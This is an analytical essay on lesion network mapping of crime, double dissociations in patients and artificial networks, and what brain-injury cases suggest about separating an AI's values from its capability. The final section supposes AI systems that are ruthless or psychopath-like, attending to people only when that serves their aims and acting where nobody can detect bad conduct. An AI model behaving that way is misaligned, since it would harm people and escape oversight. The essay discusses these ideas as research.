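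Darby's team compared this network with regions active when healthy people perform various mental tasks. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Can Brain Lesions Contribute to Criminal Behavior?*, the network included regions involved in moral judgment, decisions about value and understanding other people's thoughts, but not those involved in cognitive control or empathy. Activity at most of the lesion sites tended to rise when activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal lobe fell. Duncan's group associates fluid intelligence with areas in the same parts of the brain. If this result is right, the offenders' lesions lie in a different system from the one most important for solving new problems. However, the result comes from maps of healthy brains, and it does not show how well the 17 offenders could plan, reason or restrain an impulse.

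*The origins of evil* describes a study that mapped Darby's 17 lesions using a database of scans taken while people performed tasks, instead of resting scans. The study again implicated the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, but the maps for the individual lesions overlapped only weakly, by 29.4 percent at most. In 2025 Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues examined which bundles of nerve fibers the lesions had cut in 17 offenders, probably the same ones. Matschke reports that these bundles included the right uncinate fasciculus, which joins the inner and orbital parts of the frontal lobe to the front of the temporal lobe and the amygdala. Kletenik's team warned that brain images alone cannot establish the cause of a crime.

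Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, searched the medical literature for people who became aggressive or irritable after a lesion and found 61. Only 23 of the lesions were in the frontal lobes. The maps for the 61 lesions had little in common (their average correlation was 0.24), so the team had a computer sort them by similarity. It produced two groups:

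| | Smaller group (14 lesions) | Larger group (47 lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main connections | Anterior cingulate cortex, insula, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia | vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex, front of the temporal lobes, hippocampus, amygdala |
| Most similar to lesions that cause | Akinetic mutism, an extreme loss of the will to move or speak | Confabulation, the telling of false memories without intent to deceive |
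| Patients with a reported crime | 5 (36%) | 25 (53%) |
| Correlation with an aggression network from 182 other patients with head injuries | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Miller and colleagues suggest that the smaller group became aggressive because their motivation was disturbed, and the larger group because they lost inhibition. The case reports do not support this, since the team found no clear difference in behavior between the groups. With only 14 people in one group, the gap in crime rates could easily be due to chance. This kind of sorting program will also divide almost any collection into groups whose members resemble one another. The larger group, whose network resembles Darby's, hardly matched the independent network from the 182 patients.

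Miller's team proposes that aggression in both groups comes from a combined failure of emotion and cognitive control. This interpretation also conflicts with Darby's conclusion about cognitive control, although Darby is a coauthor of both studies. Impulsive aggression and crime are different things, so both conclusions could be right. But the two studies are not independent evidence, because 29 of the 61 patients had taken part in the earlier research on crime, and 11 had entered the new study only because their crimes were violent.

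### A method that may always give the same map

In late 2024 the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel noticed that a published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. He then found similar maps for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. In January 2026 his team argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that lesion network mapping itself produces this similarity. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that the same regions kept appearing, including the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, and that randomly placed lesions gave essentially the same map as real ones. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) attributes this to repeated use of one standard map of the brain's connections.

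The problem is easiest to see in a simplified version of the calculation that averages the connections instead of counting the strong ones. The value at place *j* on the final map is then

M_j = (r_1j + r_2j + … + r_nj) / n

where n is the number of lesions and r_kj is the correlation, in healthy people, between the site of lesion *k* and place *j*. If the lesions are scattered widely, M_j approaches the average correlation between place *j* and the whole brain. That average depends on place *j* alone and has nothing to do with the symptom. For example, suppose that a hub correlates at 0.5 with each of ten lesion sites, while a quieter place correlates at 0.8 with one site and 0.1 with the other nine. The hub scores 0.5 and the quieter place only 0.17, and the hub would also win for ten scattered lesions that caused something else.

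The psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi and the neurologist Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and is another coauthor of Darby's study, replied in a preprint in February. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Siddiqi once had the same doubt and tried to make the method fail. He and Fox say that the critics left out the fourth step, the comparison with lesions that cause other symptoms, and that real data analyzed with that step give results specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel answers that no further test can fix a method that draws every network from a single set of connections. Fox concedes that his group never published clear instructions for the analysis, so readers could easily miss how important the comparison is.

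The claim that the maps contain no specific information now looks too strong. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, moved each set of lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and overlap, and accepted only connections that were stronger than random placement would produce. Lesions that impair sight still mapped to the visual cortex, and lesions that cause memory loss still mapped to the hippocampus, among other areas. No connections for migraine passed the test. The migraine data consisted of only 11 areas of reduced gray matter, which may have been too few, but the result suggests that some published networks are products of the method.

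### What remains of the crime network

Cui's team did not test crime. The criticism applies less to Darby's network than to many others, because his team compared it with lesions that cause four other syndromes, and Miller's team later compared 40 lesions from offenders with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms. Both comparisons found connections specific to crime. The network also centers on the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal lobes, whereas the map that the critics kept finding features the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The map for Miller's smaller aggression group looks much more like the critics' map, although the group's connections to the anterior cingulate cortex remained significant in the comparison with the 716 lesions.

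The replication in 23 further offenders is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2018. It used the same kind of standard connection data, so if the method is biased toward certain regions, the bias would appear in both groups. The comparison with 716 lesions is also an easy test to pass. Cui and colleagues point out that a pool of lesions with many unrelated effects is close to a random scatter, so comparing against it cannot distinguish a symptom from similar ones.

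A stricter test would compare offenders with people who had similar lesions but obeyed the law. Miller's team came closest by dividing the larger aggression group into 25 patients with a reported crime and 22 without one. Lesions in both subgroups were connected to the vmPFC, but the offenders' lesions had stronger connections to the lower inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The second subgroup may still include offenders, because patients were placed there if their case reports did not mention a crime.

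The least secure conclusion is that crime involves moral and value-based decisions but not cognitive control. It depends on comparing one map with others, and Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, notes that such correlations cannot show which part of a network causes a symptom. The evidence is stronger that people have turned to crime after damage to many different parts of the brain, often parts connected to the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal lobes. We still cannot predict from this what a particular patient will do. Fox told Harvard (2017) that the approach's predictive value was unknown. Measuring it would require following people from the time of their injury, including those who never commit crimes.

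## What a dissociation shows about how a system is organized

The conclusions drawn from EVR, the Iowa children and the patients with dementia all rest on the inference that if damage takes away one ability and spares another, the two must depend at least partly on different things. Psychologists have examined this inference most closely for memory and reading, which are easier to score than conduct. They have also tested it by damaging small artificial networks whose organization they already knew.

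### How the inference works

Two memory patients illustrate this inference well. Surgeons removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from a man known as HM, who afterwards could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits he had just heard. Most psychologists in the 1960s thought that information passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, so they could easily explain HM as having lost only the last stage. KF, who had an injury to the left parietal lobe, had the opposite problem. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. He could not have done so if everything had to pass through short-term memory. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to Tim Shallice, he told her the case was theoretically impossible. They later published it together, and it helped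 persuade psychologists that information can reach long-term memory by another route.

Researchers need several assumptions to draw conclusions about the healthy mind from such patients, which the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza discussed in 1986. The mind must consist of somewhat independent components. Healthy people must all have the same components, or else two patients would provide evidence about two different designs. Damage may weaken or remove a component, but it must not reorganize the others or add anything new. Caramazza also argued that researchers should study patients one at a time, because an average over people with different damage does not describe any of them.

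Some patients with frontal damage do not fit these assumptions well. K.M. became violent after his injury and calmed down when a surgeon removed the scarred tissue, so the injury seems to have added something harmful. Tranel's results from four matched patients suggest that the left and right halves of the vmPFC may matter differently in men and women, in which case healthy people's brains are not all organized the same way.

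Martha Farah argued in 1994 that damage to one part of the brain can change how the undamaged parts work, because the parts constantly exchange signals. One of her examples was patients who lose their knowledge of living things, including facts that have nothing to do with appearance. In a network model, damage to the units that stored what things look like was enough to produce this loss, because most of the network's knowledge about living things was visual and the few other facts needed its support. A doctor who saw only the patients' answers might have inferred that the brain has a separate store of knowledge about living things. The psychologist David Plaut disagreed with Farah in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). He held that such models count against the idea of parts dedicated to single functions, but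 not against the assumption that damage has local effects.

### One shared resource

Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same mental resource, of which a healthy person has 100 units. Task A needs 40 units and task B needs 70. After an injury that leaves 55 units, the person fails B and passes A, although both tasks use the same machinery. Shallice calls this a resource artifact. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. EVR could be another example, because running a household and keeping a job may take more of whatever he lost than a Wechsler test does.

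An injury to this resource could not produce the opposite patient, one who fails A but passes B, because anyone who passes B has at least 70 units, which is more than enough for A. Finding such a patient would rule out this explanation.

Most real tests give scores instead of a pass or a fail, so the argument needs more care. In 1988 Shallice pointed out that one patient can do better on task A and another on task B even if both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose that the score on B equals the number of units of the resource left, but the score on A stays high under mild damage and drops sharply when the damage is worse.

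| | Units left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly injured patient | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| Severely injured patient | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The mildly injured patient is better at A than at B, and the severely injured patient is better at B than at A. But the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both tasks. Shallice therefore compares the patients with each other. One of them must do significantly better than the other on A and significantly worse on B, so that their scores cross over. A single resource cannot produce this. Let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be the scores of someone with r units left, and assume that more units never lower a score. Then

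if r₁ ≥ r₂, then f_A(r₁) ≥ f_A(r₂) and f_B(r₁) ≥ f_B(r₂)

and the patient with more of the resource can't be the worse one on either task.

The assumption that more of a quantity never hurts performance can fail. Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to this problem, which they first raised in 1988. Caution, for instance, may improve someone's proofreading but slow their typing. A very cautious person and a careless one would then form a double dissociation, although they differ in only one quantity. Similarly, patients with vmPFC damage and patients with hippocampal damage may just lie at opposite ends of one scale, since their arousal and their answers to the moral dilemmas differed from those of healthy people in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. Two tasks pass it if their scores rise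 together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. A single quantity cannot produce both patterns if it always helps a given task or always harms it.

### Shared parts that matter unequally

Even when one patient scores higher on the first task and another scores higher on the second, the two tasks may depend on nearly all the same parts of the system. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines a scientist who tries to work out the structure of the digestive system from what people can eat. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The scientist might infer that there are two digestive systems, when in fact the same organs digest both foods and the difference lies in some small chemical process.

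The small part can even be shared by both tasks. Chater describes an athlete who has blisters from too much javelin throwing but can still put the shot, and another with the reverse problem. Both events use the whole body and the same hand, but they put pressure on different patches of skin. A small change to the earlier example gives the same result. Suppose both tasks need two modules, M1 and M2, each with 100 units in a healthy person.

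| | Units needed from M1 | Units needed from M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 40 | 70 |
| Task B | 70 | 40 |

An injury that reduces M1 to 55 units stops B and spares A, while one that reduces M2 to 55 units stops A and spares B. The two patients form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither task has a part of its own. A researcher could correctly infer that the system has at least two parts and that the tasks depend on them to different degrees, but would be wrong to call either part "the A module".

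Chater's last example involves backup methods. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write properly on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Healthy people use their legs and their right hand for both tasks, so the double dissociation comes entirely from the backup methods available to each person. Backup may also explain the dissociation in A and B, the Iowa patients injured in infancy, if other tissue took over the functions needed for intelligence but not those needed for conduct.

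### How much patients can tell us

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour asks which designs of the mind researchers could tell apart if they eventually saw every combination of losses that each design allows. He treats the mind as a set of modules joined by one-way paths, and at first assumes that damage removes a module or path completely.

Four abilities might all depend on one central module: repeating a heard word, writing it down, reading a written word aloud and copying it. If so, a patient who can still repeat heard words and copy written ones must have that module intact, along with hearing, sight, speech and writing. The patient should therefore also be able to write down heard words and read written ones aloud. A patient who has lost only the ability to read aloud would show that this design is wrong.

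Under such assumptions, researchers can settle many questions about the system's design. They should adopt a design that allows every combination of losses seen so far and as few others as possible, and revise it when a new kind of patient appears. In favorable cases they will reach the right design, but they can never be sure they have, because the next patient may not fit it. Some designs allow exactly the same combinations of losses, so this evidence cannot distinguish between them. Double dissociations have no special status in this method, because the only evidence it uses is which combinations of losses occur.

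Inferring the design from patients becomes much harder if a module can be partly damaged. A weakened central module might fail only at the most demanding of its four tasks. If that task is reading aloud, the patient who seemed to refute the design would be consistent with it. Glymour calls finding the design "hopeless" under these conditions, unless researchers already know which ability demands the most of each module. Nobody knows how much keeping a job demands of any part of the brain compared with solving one of Raven's puzzles, so his warning applies to patients like EVR.

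Davies agrees that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself, but thinks that critics are attacking a claim few neuropsychologists make. No science deduces its theories from its data. Scientists draw up a list of possible explanations and choose the best, and a double dissociation can make one of them more probable than another. Let T₁ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ the theory that each task has its own system, and DD the discovery that two patients form a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

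P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The odds in favor of two systems after the discovery equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the discovery is if there are two systems than if there is one.

Davies illustrates this with an invented brain that has only two locations. If there is one system, two patients form a double dissociation with a probability of 0.001. If there are two systems, both may be spread over the whole brain, and the probability is again 0.001. Or each system may have its own location, and then the probability is 0.1 if the patients' lesions are in different places and zero if they are in the same place. Treating these possibilities as equally likely, Davies calculates that two systems would produce a double dissociation with an average probability of 0.0255. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds of two systems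 over one by 25.5, or by 50.5 if scans show that the lesions are in different places. After seeing such scans, someone who initially thought one system was a thousand times as likely as two would still favor one system, but by only about 20 to one.

The numbers are made up, but the example shows why Teuber insisted on lesions in different places. The example also makes the lesion maps more useful, since they mostly place fluid intelligence well away from the vmPFC.

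The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012) that inferences from dissociations are better justified than inferences from brain activity during a task. Chater thinks brain scans have much the same weakness as patient data, since two tasks may activate different spots but share almost all their machinery. These views are compatible, because inferences from dissociations could be better than inferences from scans and still be unreliable.

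### Rules and exceptions in small networks

Researchers can inspect every part of a trained network and damage it as often as they like. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) used networks with eight input units, 16 units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and eight output units. Each input was a string of eight ones and zeros, which the network usually had to copy. If the string began with 1111 or 0000, the network had to flip each of the last three digits, so that 11110101 became 11110010. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 followed the exception, and the researchers did not build in a separate part to handle the exception.

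After training, Bullinaria and Chater damaged the network in various ways. The table gives the strongest dissociations they found in a typical network.

| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Scaling weights at random | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
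| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Damaging all the weights at once always hurt the exception more than the regular cases. Removing a single unit or connection could hurt the exception either more or less than the regular cases, and the two connections in the table give a double dissociation.

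Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the result would carry over to larger networks, let alone brains. Their network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but some units and connections still mattered so much that losing just one caused a dissociation. They also found that significance tests did little to rule out spurious dissociations. In 10,000 trials on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing that damage could remove, they found 85 differences between rule and exception so large that chance should have produced about one.

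Their doubts were justified. Bullinaria's 2005 chapter *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reports that the apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. Regular patterns survived and irregular ones failed, whether he and Chater removed hidden units, removed connections, shrank the weights or added noise.

The explanation lies in how an output unit adds up its inputs. For a given pattern, output unit *i* receives the total

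S_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j

where a_j is the activity of hidden unit *j* and w_ij is the weight of the connection between them. The unit's output counts as correct if S_i is above 2.2 when the unit should be on, or below −2.2 when it should be off. Regular patterns reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them sooner and their totals end up further from these limits. Suppose that the total is 10 for a regular pattern and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network each hidden unit contributes only a little. Removing half of them at random cuts both totals roughly in half, to 5 and 2, and only the irregular pattern fails.

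In a small network, one hidden unit's contribution may be larger than the total, because other units partly cancel it. Losing that unit can then ruin a regular pattern. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 hidden units but very few in one with 100. He concludes that a model may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its behavior under damage is reliable.

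He did produce one double dissociation in a large network. Practice protects a pattern just as regularity does, so he presented the irregular patterns about 30 times as often as the regular ones. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular patterns, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. By comparing removed units with removed connections at carefully chosen amounts of damage, he obtained scores that crossed over. This took a delicate balance, but similar balances may occur naturally, because irregular words in real languages tend to be common. Rare irregular words die out or become regular.

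Random damage can also produce a double dissociation. Davies describes a 2006 experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form noun plurals and past tenses. They then made 13,720 copies and removed a different random 1 percent of the connections from each. In 126 copies, accuracy on regular verbs stayed at 95 percent or more of its original level while accuracy on irregular verbs fell to half or less. The reverse happened in one copy.

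From these figures Davies estimates that a double dissociation has a probability of about 1.3 in a million if there is only one system. That is roughly the chance for two copies picked at random, but doctors do not pick the patients they write about at random. Someone who searched all 13,720 copies and reported the two strangest would have a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such cases as the two tails of a bell curve. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that researchers should count how often each pattern occurs. A single system might produce a ratio as uneven as 126 to 1, whereas two separate systems should produce a more even one.

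### A reading network with two kinds of damage

Some brain injuries impair the reading of concrete words, such as "rope", more than abstract words, such as "fact", and others do the reverse. Bullinaria cites a patient, CAV, who read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones. Another patient, PW, read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Because the two patients show opposite patterns, a single shared resource will not explain both.

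In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut reproduced this pattern in a network from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993). The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with small groups of hidden units between them. It learned 40 words. The letter units first produced a rough version of a word's meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" units then corrected in several steps until it matched the exact meaning.

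Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features than abstract ones. McClelland and Lupyan explain that concrete words therefore made better use of the loop and depended less on the direct connections from the letters. When Plaut removed 20 percent of the direct connections, the network did very poorly on abstract words and kept more of the concrete ones. When he removed 70 percent of the connections to the clean-up units, it did worse on concrete words. Every connection had helped with both kinds of word. This is the case of M1 and M2 again, except that training produced the unequal demands.

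Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes the description "without modularity". The direct connections and the clean-up loop are in different places and do different jobs, so one could reasonably call them modules. Psychologists disagree about what the word means. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to most information from outside, but the psychologist Max Coltheart requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word to reduce confusion. Someone who knew only the network's reading errors could have correctly inferred that it had two parts, but might well have wrongly concluded that one was for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

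Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size and found that their effects varied enough to raise doubts about conclusions from single patients. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, examined this variation in a simpler network without hidden units. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 features of meaning, and the features connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of either the connections from letters to features or those among the features.

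Damage between letters and meanings usually harmed performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. The same kind of lesion in the same place thus produced both kinds of "patient". Damage to the connections among the features of meaning nearly always harmed performance on concrete words more, so even this very simple network had developed a partial division of labor.

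Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small. With 100 copies and only 20 abstract words, chance alone would probably make some copies better at one kind and some better at the other. Shallice's test requires significant differences, and by that standard their double dissociation from damage to a single place is much less convincing than Plaut's from damage to two.

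### What pattern the human cases would need

Shallice's test would require patients who behave badly to score significantly higher on intelligence tests than other patients who behave well. There would also have to be evidence that each group had declined from an earlier level, and the two groups' lesions would have to be in different places. Researchers would have to choose the patients by lesion, because a search for striking cases could find a few of each kind by chance.

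EVR and similar patients provide the first half of this pattern, apart from the doubts about their fluid intelligence and planning. The evidence for the other half is much less complete. Alzheimer's disease and bvFTD differ only in degree. C.L.A., the comparison patient for J.S., behaved decently with a much lower verbal IQ than EVR's, so his results and EVR's cross over. However, C.L.A.'s score was ordinary and may never have been higher. Many people with lifelong intellectual disabilities are considerate, but they did not lose an intelligence they once had, so their lives are evidence about learning rather than damage.

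Group studies come somewhat closer to showing a double dissociation. Among American veterans with head wounds, aggression and low general intelligence were associated with damage to largely different brain areas, but this does not show that the veterans who lost intelligence remained considerate. A better test would compare patients who have damage to the outer surface of the right frontal lobe, which Cipolotti's team linked to low scores on Raven's Matrices, with patients who have vmPFC lesions of similar size. The double dissociation would be close to complete if relatives of the first group reported no change in the patients' conduct and the second group kept normal scores on the same puzzles.

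Without such a study, we can't rule out that conduct and intelligence depend on the same resource and that conduct needs more of it. This is not the most likely explanation. If it were right, damage that lowered intelligence should nearly always impair conduct too, wherever in the brain it occurred. None of the seven Iowa patients with childhood damage outside the prefrontal cortex had severe social problems, but their IQs were average or better, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

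Even a complete double dissociation would not show that a part of the brain is devoted to morality. Damage to the vmPFC makes it harder to change a choice when its results change, an ability people need in card games, in business and when a friend is angry. Moral and social conduct may depend heavily on such general processes, and performance on intelligence tests may depend on them only slightly, much as Plaut's network relied on its clean-up loop to different degrees for abstract and concrete words.

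A single patient who has lost good conduct but kept a high IQ proves that a system can lose one function and keep another, whether or not the system is made of modules. Bullinaria and Chater produced such a loss in a network with no separate parts by scaling all its weights. In a network like that, though, the loss tends to go in one direction. If good conduct demands more of the system than intelligence tests do, general damage could destroy good conduct and spare test scores, but not the reverse.

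## The argument from brain injury to artificial networks

People who apply cases like EVR's to AI rarely spell out their argument. It could run as follows:

1. Some people lose moral conduct after a brain injury but keep their general ability.
2. Therefore, moral conduct and general ability depend at least partly on different parts or processes of the brain.
3. Artificial networks resemble brains in the respects that make this separation possible.
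4. Therefore, an artificial network's values and its general capability can come apart.

The evidence that general ability survives these injuries is good if ability means a score on an IQ test, but poor if it includes running one's own life. Intelligence and moral conduct probably depend on different parts of the brain or different processes, but this is not certain, because nobody has found the complete double dissociation that would rule out a single shared resource. Studies of patients cannot show that artificial networks resemble brains, and without that resemblance the cases don't support any conclusion about AI.

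### Sutskever's patient and the value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, described such a patient in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. As he remembered it, a stroke or an accident had left a man without any emotion. The man spoke well, solved small puzzles and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. The story resembles EVR's, apart from the cause of the damage.

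Sutskever wondered whether pretraining, a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, can supply everything that evolution has given people. When Patel asked what would correspond to emotions in machine learning, Sutskever suggested a value function.

The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to a high score. In the simplest version the score arrives only at the end, so a system that works on a problem for thousands of steps learns nothing until it has finished. A value function estimates along the way how much reward is still to come:

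V(s) = expected total reward from situation s onward

If a step leads from situation s to situation s′ and earns a reward r, the system's prospects have changed by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and estimates its chance of winning at 60 percent. It then loses its queen, and the estimate falls to 20 percent. No reward has arrived yet, so the prediction error δ is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4, and the program can learn immediately that it made a bad move. The experiment in which patients learned to win points for a stranger involved the same kind of prediction error.

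Sutskever tentatively suggested that emotions adjust people's value function in a way that evolution has built in, and that people may need this to act effectively. He thought that pretraining might supply something similar, and he said that a system without a value function can do anything that a system with one can, only more slowly. He used the patient to ask what makes an agent competent, not to argue that intelligence and morality are separate. The patient would be a poor example of intact ability because he could not choose his socks.

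One objection is that the man may not have lost all emotion, and that the injury may have harmed his thinking directly. Some patients with vmPFC damage do report normal feelings, and nobody has shown that missing emotion causes their bad decisions. But these patients also have trouble giving up a choice that is no longer rewarded. This fits the comparison with a value function quite well, because they fail to update their estimate of what the choice is worth. A faulty value function may therefore describe them better than a lack of emotion does.

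### Psychopathy and artificial empathy

Other people who worry about AI argue from psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callous, manipulative and often impulsive behavior. Two experiments have especially influenced one version of this argument.

In 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested 106 men in a high-security prison. The men looked at pictures of dots and a human figure who could see all or only some of the dots, and had to report how many either they or the figure saw. People usually take longer to report their own view when the figure sees a different number, because they take in the figure's view without trying to. Men with higher psychopathy scores slowed down less. But when they had to report the figure's view, their own view distracted them as much as it did the other men. They could take someone else's perspective when asked, but did so less automatically.

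In a 2004 experiment by Blair and colleagues, participants saw eight numbers ten times each and decided each time whether to press a key. Pressing won between 1 and 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. People with psychopathy learned to press for the winning numbers as well as others did, but they kept pressing for the losing numbers more often than others did, and larger losses did not make them more careful.

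A very capable AI could still consider people's minds only when this served its aims, or learn well from rewards but badly from penalties. One proposed remedy is to make an AI predict how each of its actions would affect people, with no way to skip this step. Psychopathy usually develops early in life, so it has more to do with learning than an adult's injury does. However, the experiments measured reaction times and points, not how the men treated anyone, and players who learned poorly from penalties also lost points they could have kept.

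Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines the comparison between AI and psychopaths made in newspaper headlines. She limits it to "subclinical" psychopaths, who lack empathy and remorse but plan well and often have successful careers, because impulsive and violent people make a poor model for a machine designed to reach its goals efficiently. She also notes that the causes differ, since people with psychopathy can feel pleasure and pain, whereas on her account AI lacks guilt and compassion because it feels nothing.

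Nerantzi cites EVR, under Damasio's name for him, as evidence that people need emotion to make decisions. This suggests that an unfeeling machine could not plan perfectly unless it had some other way of ranking its options. Successful psychopaths are easier to explain, because they still want money or power and act accordingly, even though they lack guilt and compassion. EVR seems to have lost a much wider range of feelings.

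Damasio thinks AI needs something like feelings. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes a proposal that Damasio and Kingson Man published in 2019. A machine would monitor internal variables that represent its own health and try to keep them in balance. Harmful acts would upset the balance and good acts would restore it. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Damasio, argue in *Science Robotics* (2023) that artificial empathy without feeling promotes sociopathic behavior. But a machine built to maintain its own health would not automatically protect anyone else's. Its designers would have to link its variables to other people's welfare. That would require them to specify what counts as harm, which is one of the hard problems in making AI safe.

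### Norms that people follow without thinking

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) compares people to language models. In this theory, a person decides what to do by completing a pattern, as if answering a series of questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here?

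In this theory, norms are either explicit or implicit. Explicit norms are rules that people can put into words, such as laws and proverbs. A person follows one by calling it to mind, much as a chatbot follows an instruction in its prompt. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to state precisely. According to the theory, repetition has built them into the brain's connections, as training builds habits into a network's weights, so people follow them without effort.

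Leibo and colleagues interpret the effects of frontal damage as a loss of implicit norms. Patients can still behave well by deliberately following rules, but this takes up working memory and often fails. Their examples include patients whom Rolls and colleagues described in 1994. One told a staff member that another woman was much prettier, and a second picked up a staff member to hug and kiss her.

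The theory fits J.S., who knew which acts were forbidden but overlooked most offensive behavior. It also explains how EVR could give good answers in an interview and then fail in daily life. It fits the rest of EVR's case less well. His manners remained appropriate, although manners consist largely of implicit norms, and he lost his savings through a bad investment, which had nothing to do with manners. Researchers could test the theory's prediction that patients will behave worse when another task occupies their working memory.

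Leibo and colleagues' account has no numerical reward, so it conflicts with Sutskever's comparison of emotions to a value function. They acknowledge that reward-based theories can explain the same facts, but prefer their own because they consider it simpler. The patients' cases don't show which is right. If Leibo and colleagues are right, a language model that lost the habits it acquired in training might still follow written rules, but less reliably.

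### Whether good values are part of competence

The same patients can support the opposite conclusion, that an agent cannot remain capable after losing its values. Damasio reports that their personal decisions suffer as well as their social ones. Edge's *Caring Machines* argues that EVR kept the kinds of intelligence that computers can reproduce, such as long-term memory, vocabulary and mathematical reasoning, but could no longer use them. A person has to want one outcome more than another to make a decision. On this view, an AI that lost its sense of what matters would become useless before it became dangerous.

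This is a fair description of EVR, but it does not show that a capable agent needs good values. An agent must have some preferences to act, but a swindler has preferences too. To show that decency is part of competence, one would need evidence that people who care less about others also do worse for themselves.

The handle-squeezing experiment points the other way, since patients with vmPFC damage did less for a stranger but no worse for themselves. But squeezing a handle is much simpler than running a business, where someone who cheats customers may soon lose them. Over a career, concern for others may be useful even to a selfish person. That usefulness would depend on other people being able to find out about bad conduct and respond to it, and an AI might often act where nobody could.

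### How brains differ from trained networks

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, argues that evolution gave humans social instincts that keep them from pursuing their goals ruthlessly. If these instincts depend on their own brain circuits, an injury could destroy those circuits and leave much of the ability to plan intact.

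Language models have no evolved circuits of this kind. In pretraining, a model learns chemistry, grammar and manners with the same weights and the same measure of error. According to the essay, a model that imitates people would probably be fairly decent, because most people are not ruthless, but a system that searches for whatever actions achieve a goal, as reinforcement learning encourages, would probably be ruthless. One reply is that a model trained on human text may keep humanlike goals during later reinforcement learning. Developers now use both kinds of training, so it matters a great deal how much reinforcement learning changes what a model learned from human text.

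Even when a network learns everything in the same way, its functions need not be inseparable. Plaut's reading network developed a partial division of labor that nobody had assigned to it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looks for something similar in language models, using six probes. Each probe is a simple formula that detects from a model's internal activity whether a text concerns one moral topic, such as harm, fairness or loyalty. It corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and the similarity of two directions u and v is their cosine:

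cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For the six moral topics it averaged 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees), which was higher than for a matched set of topics unrelated to morals. The moral topics therefore share something specific to them, although the model does not treat them all alike.

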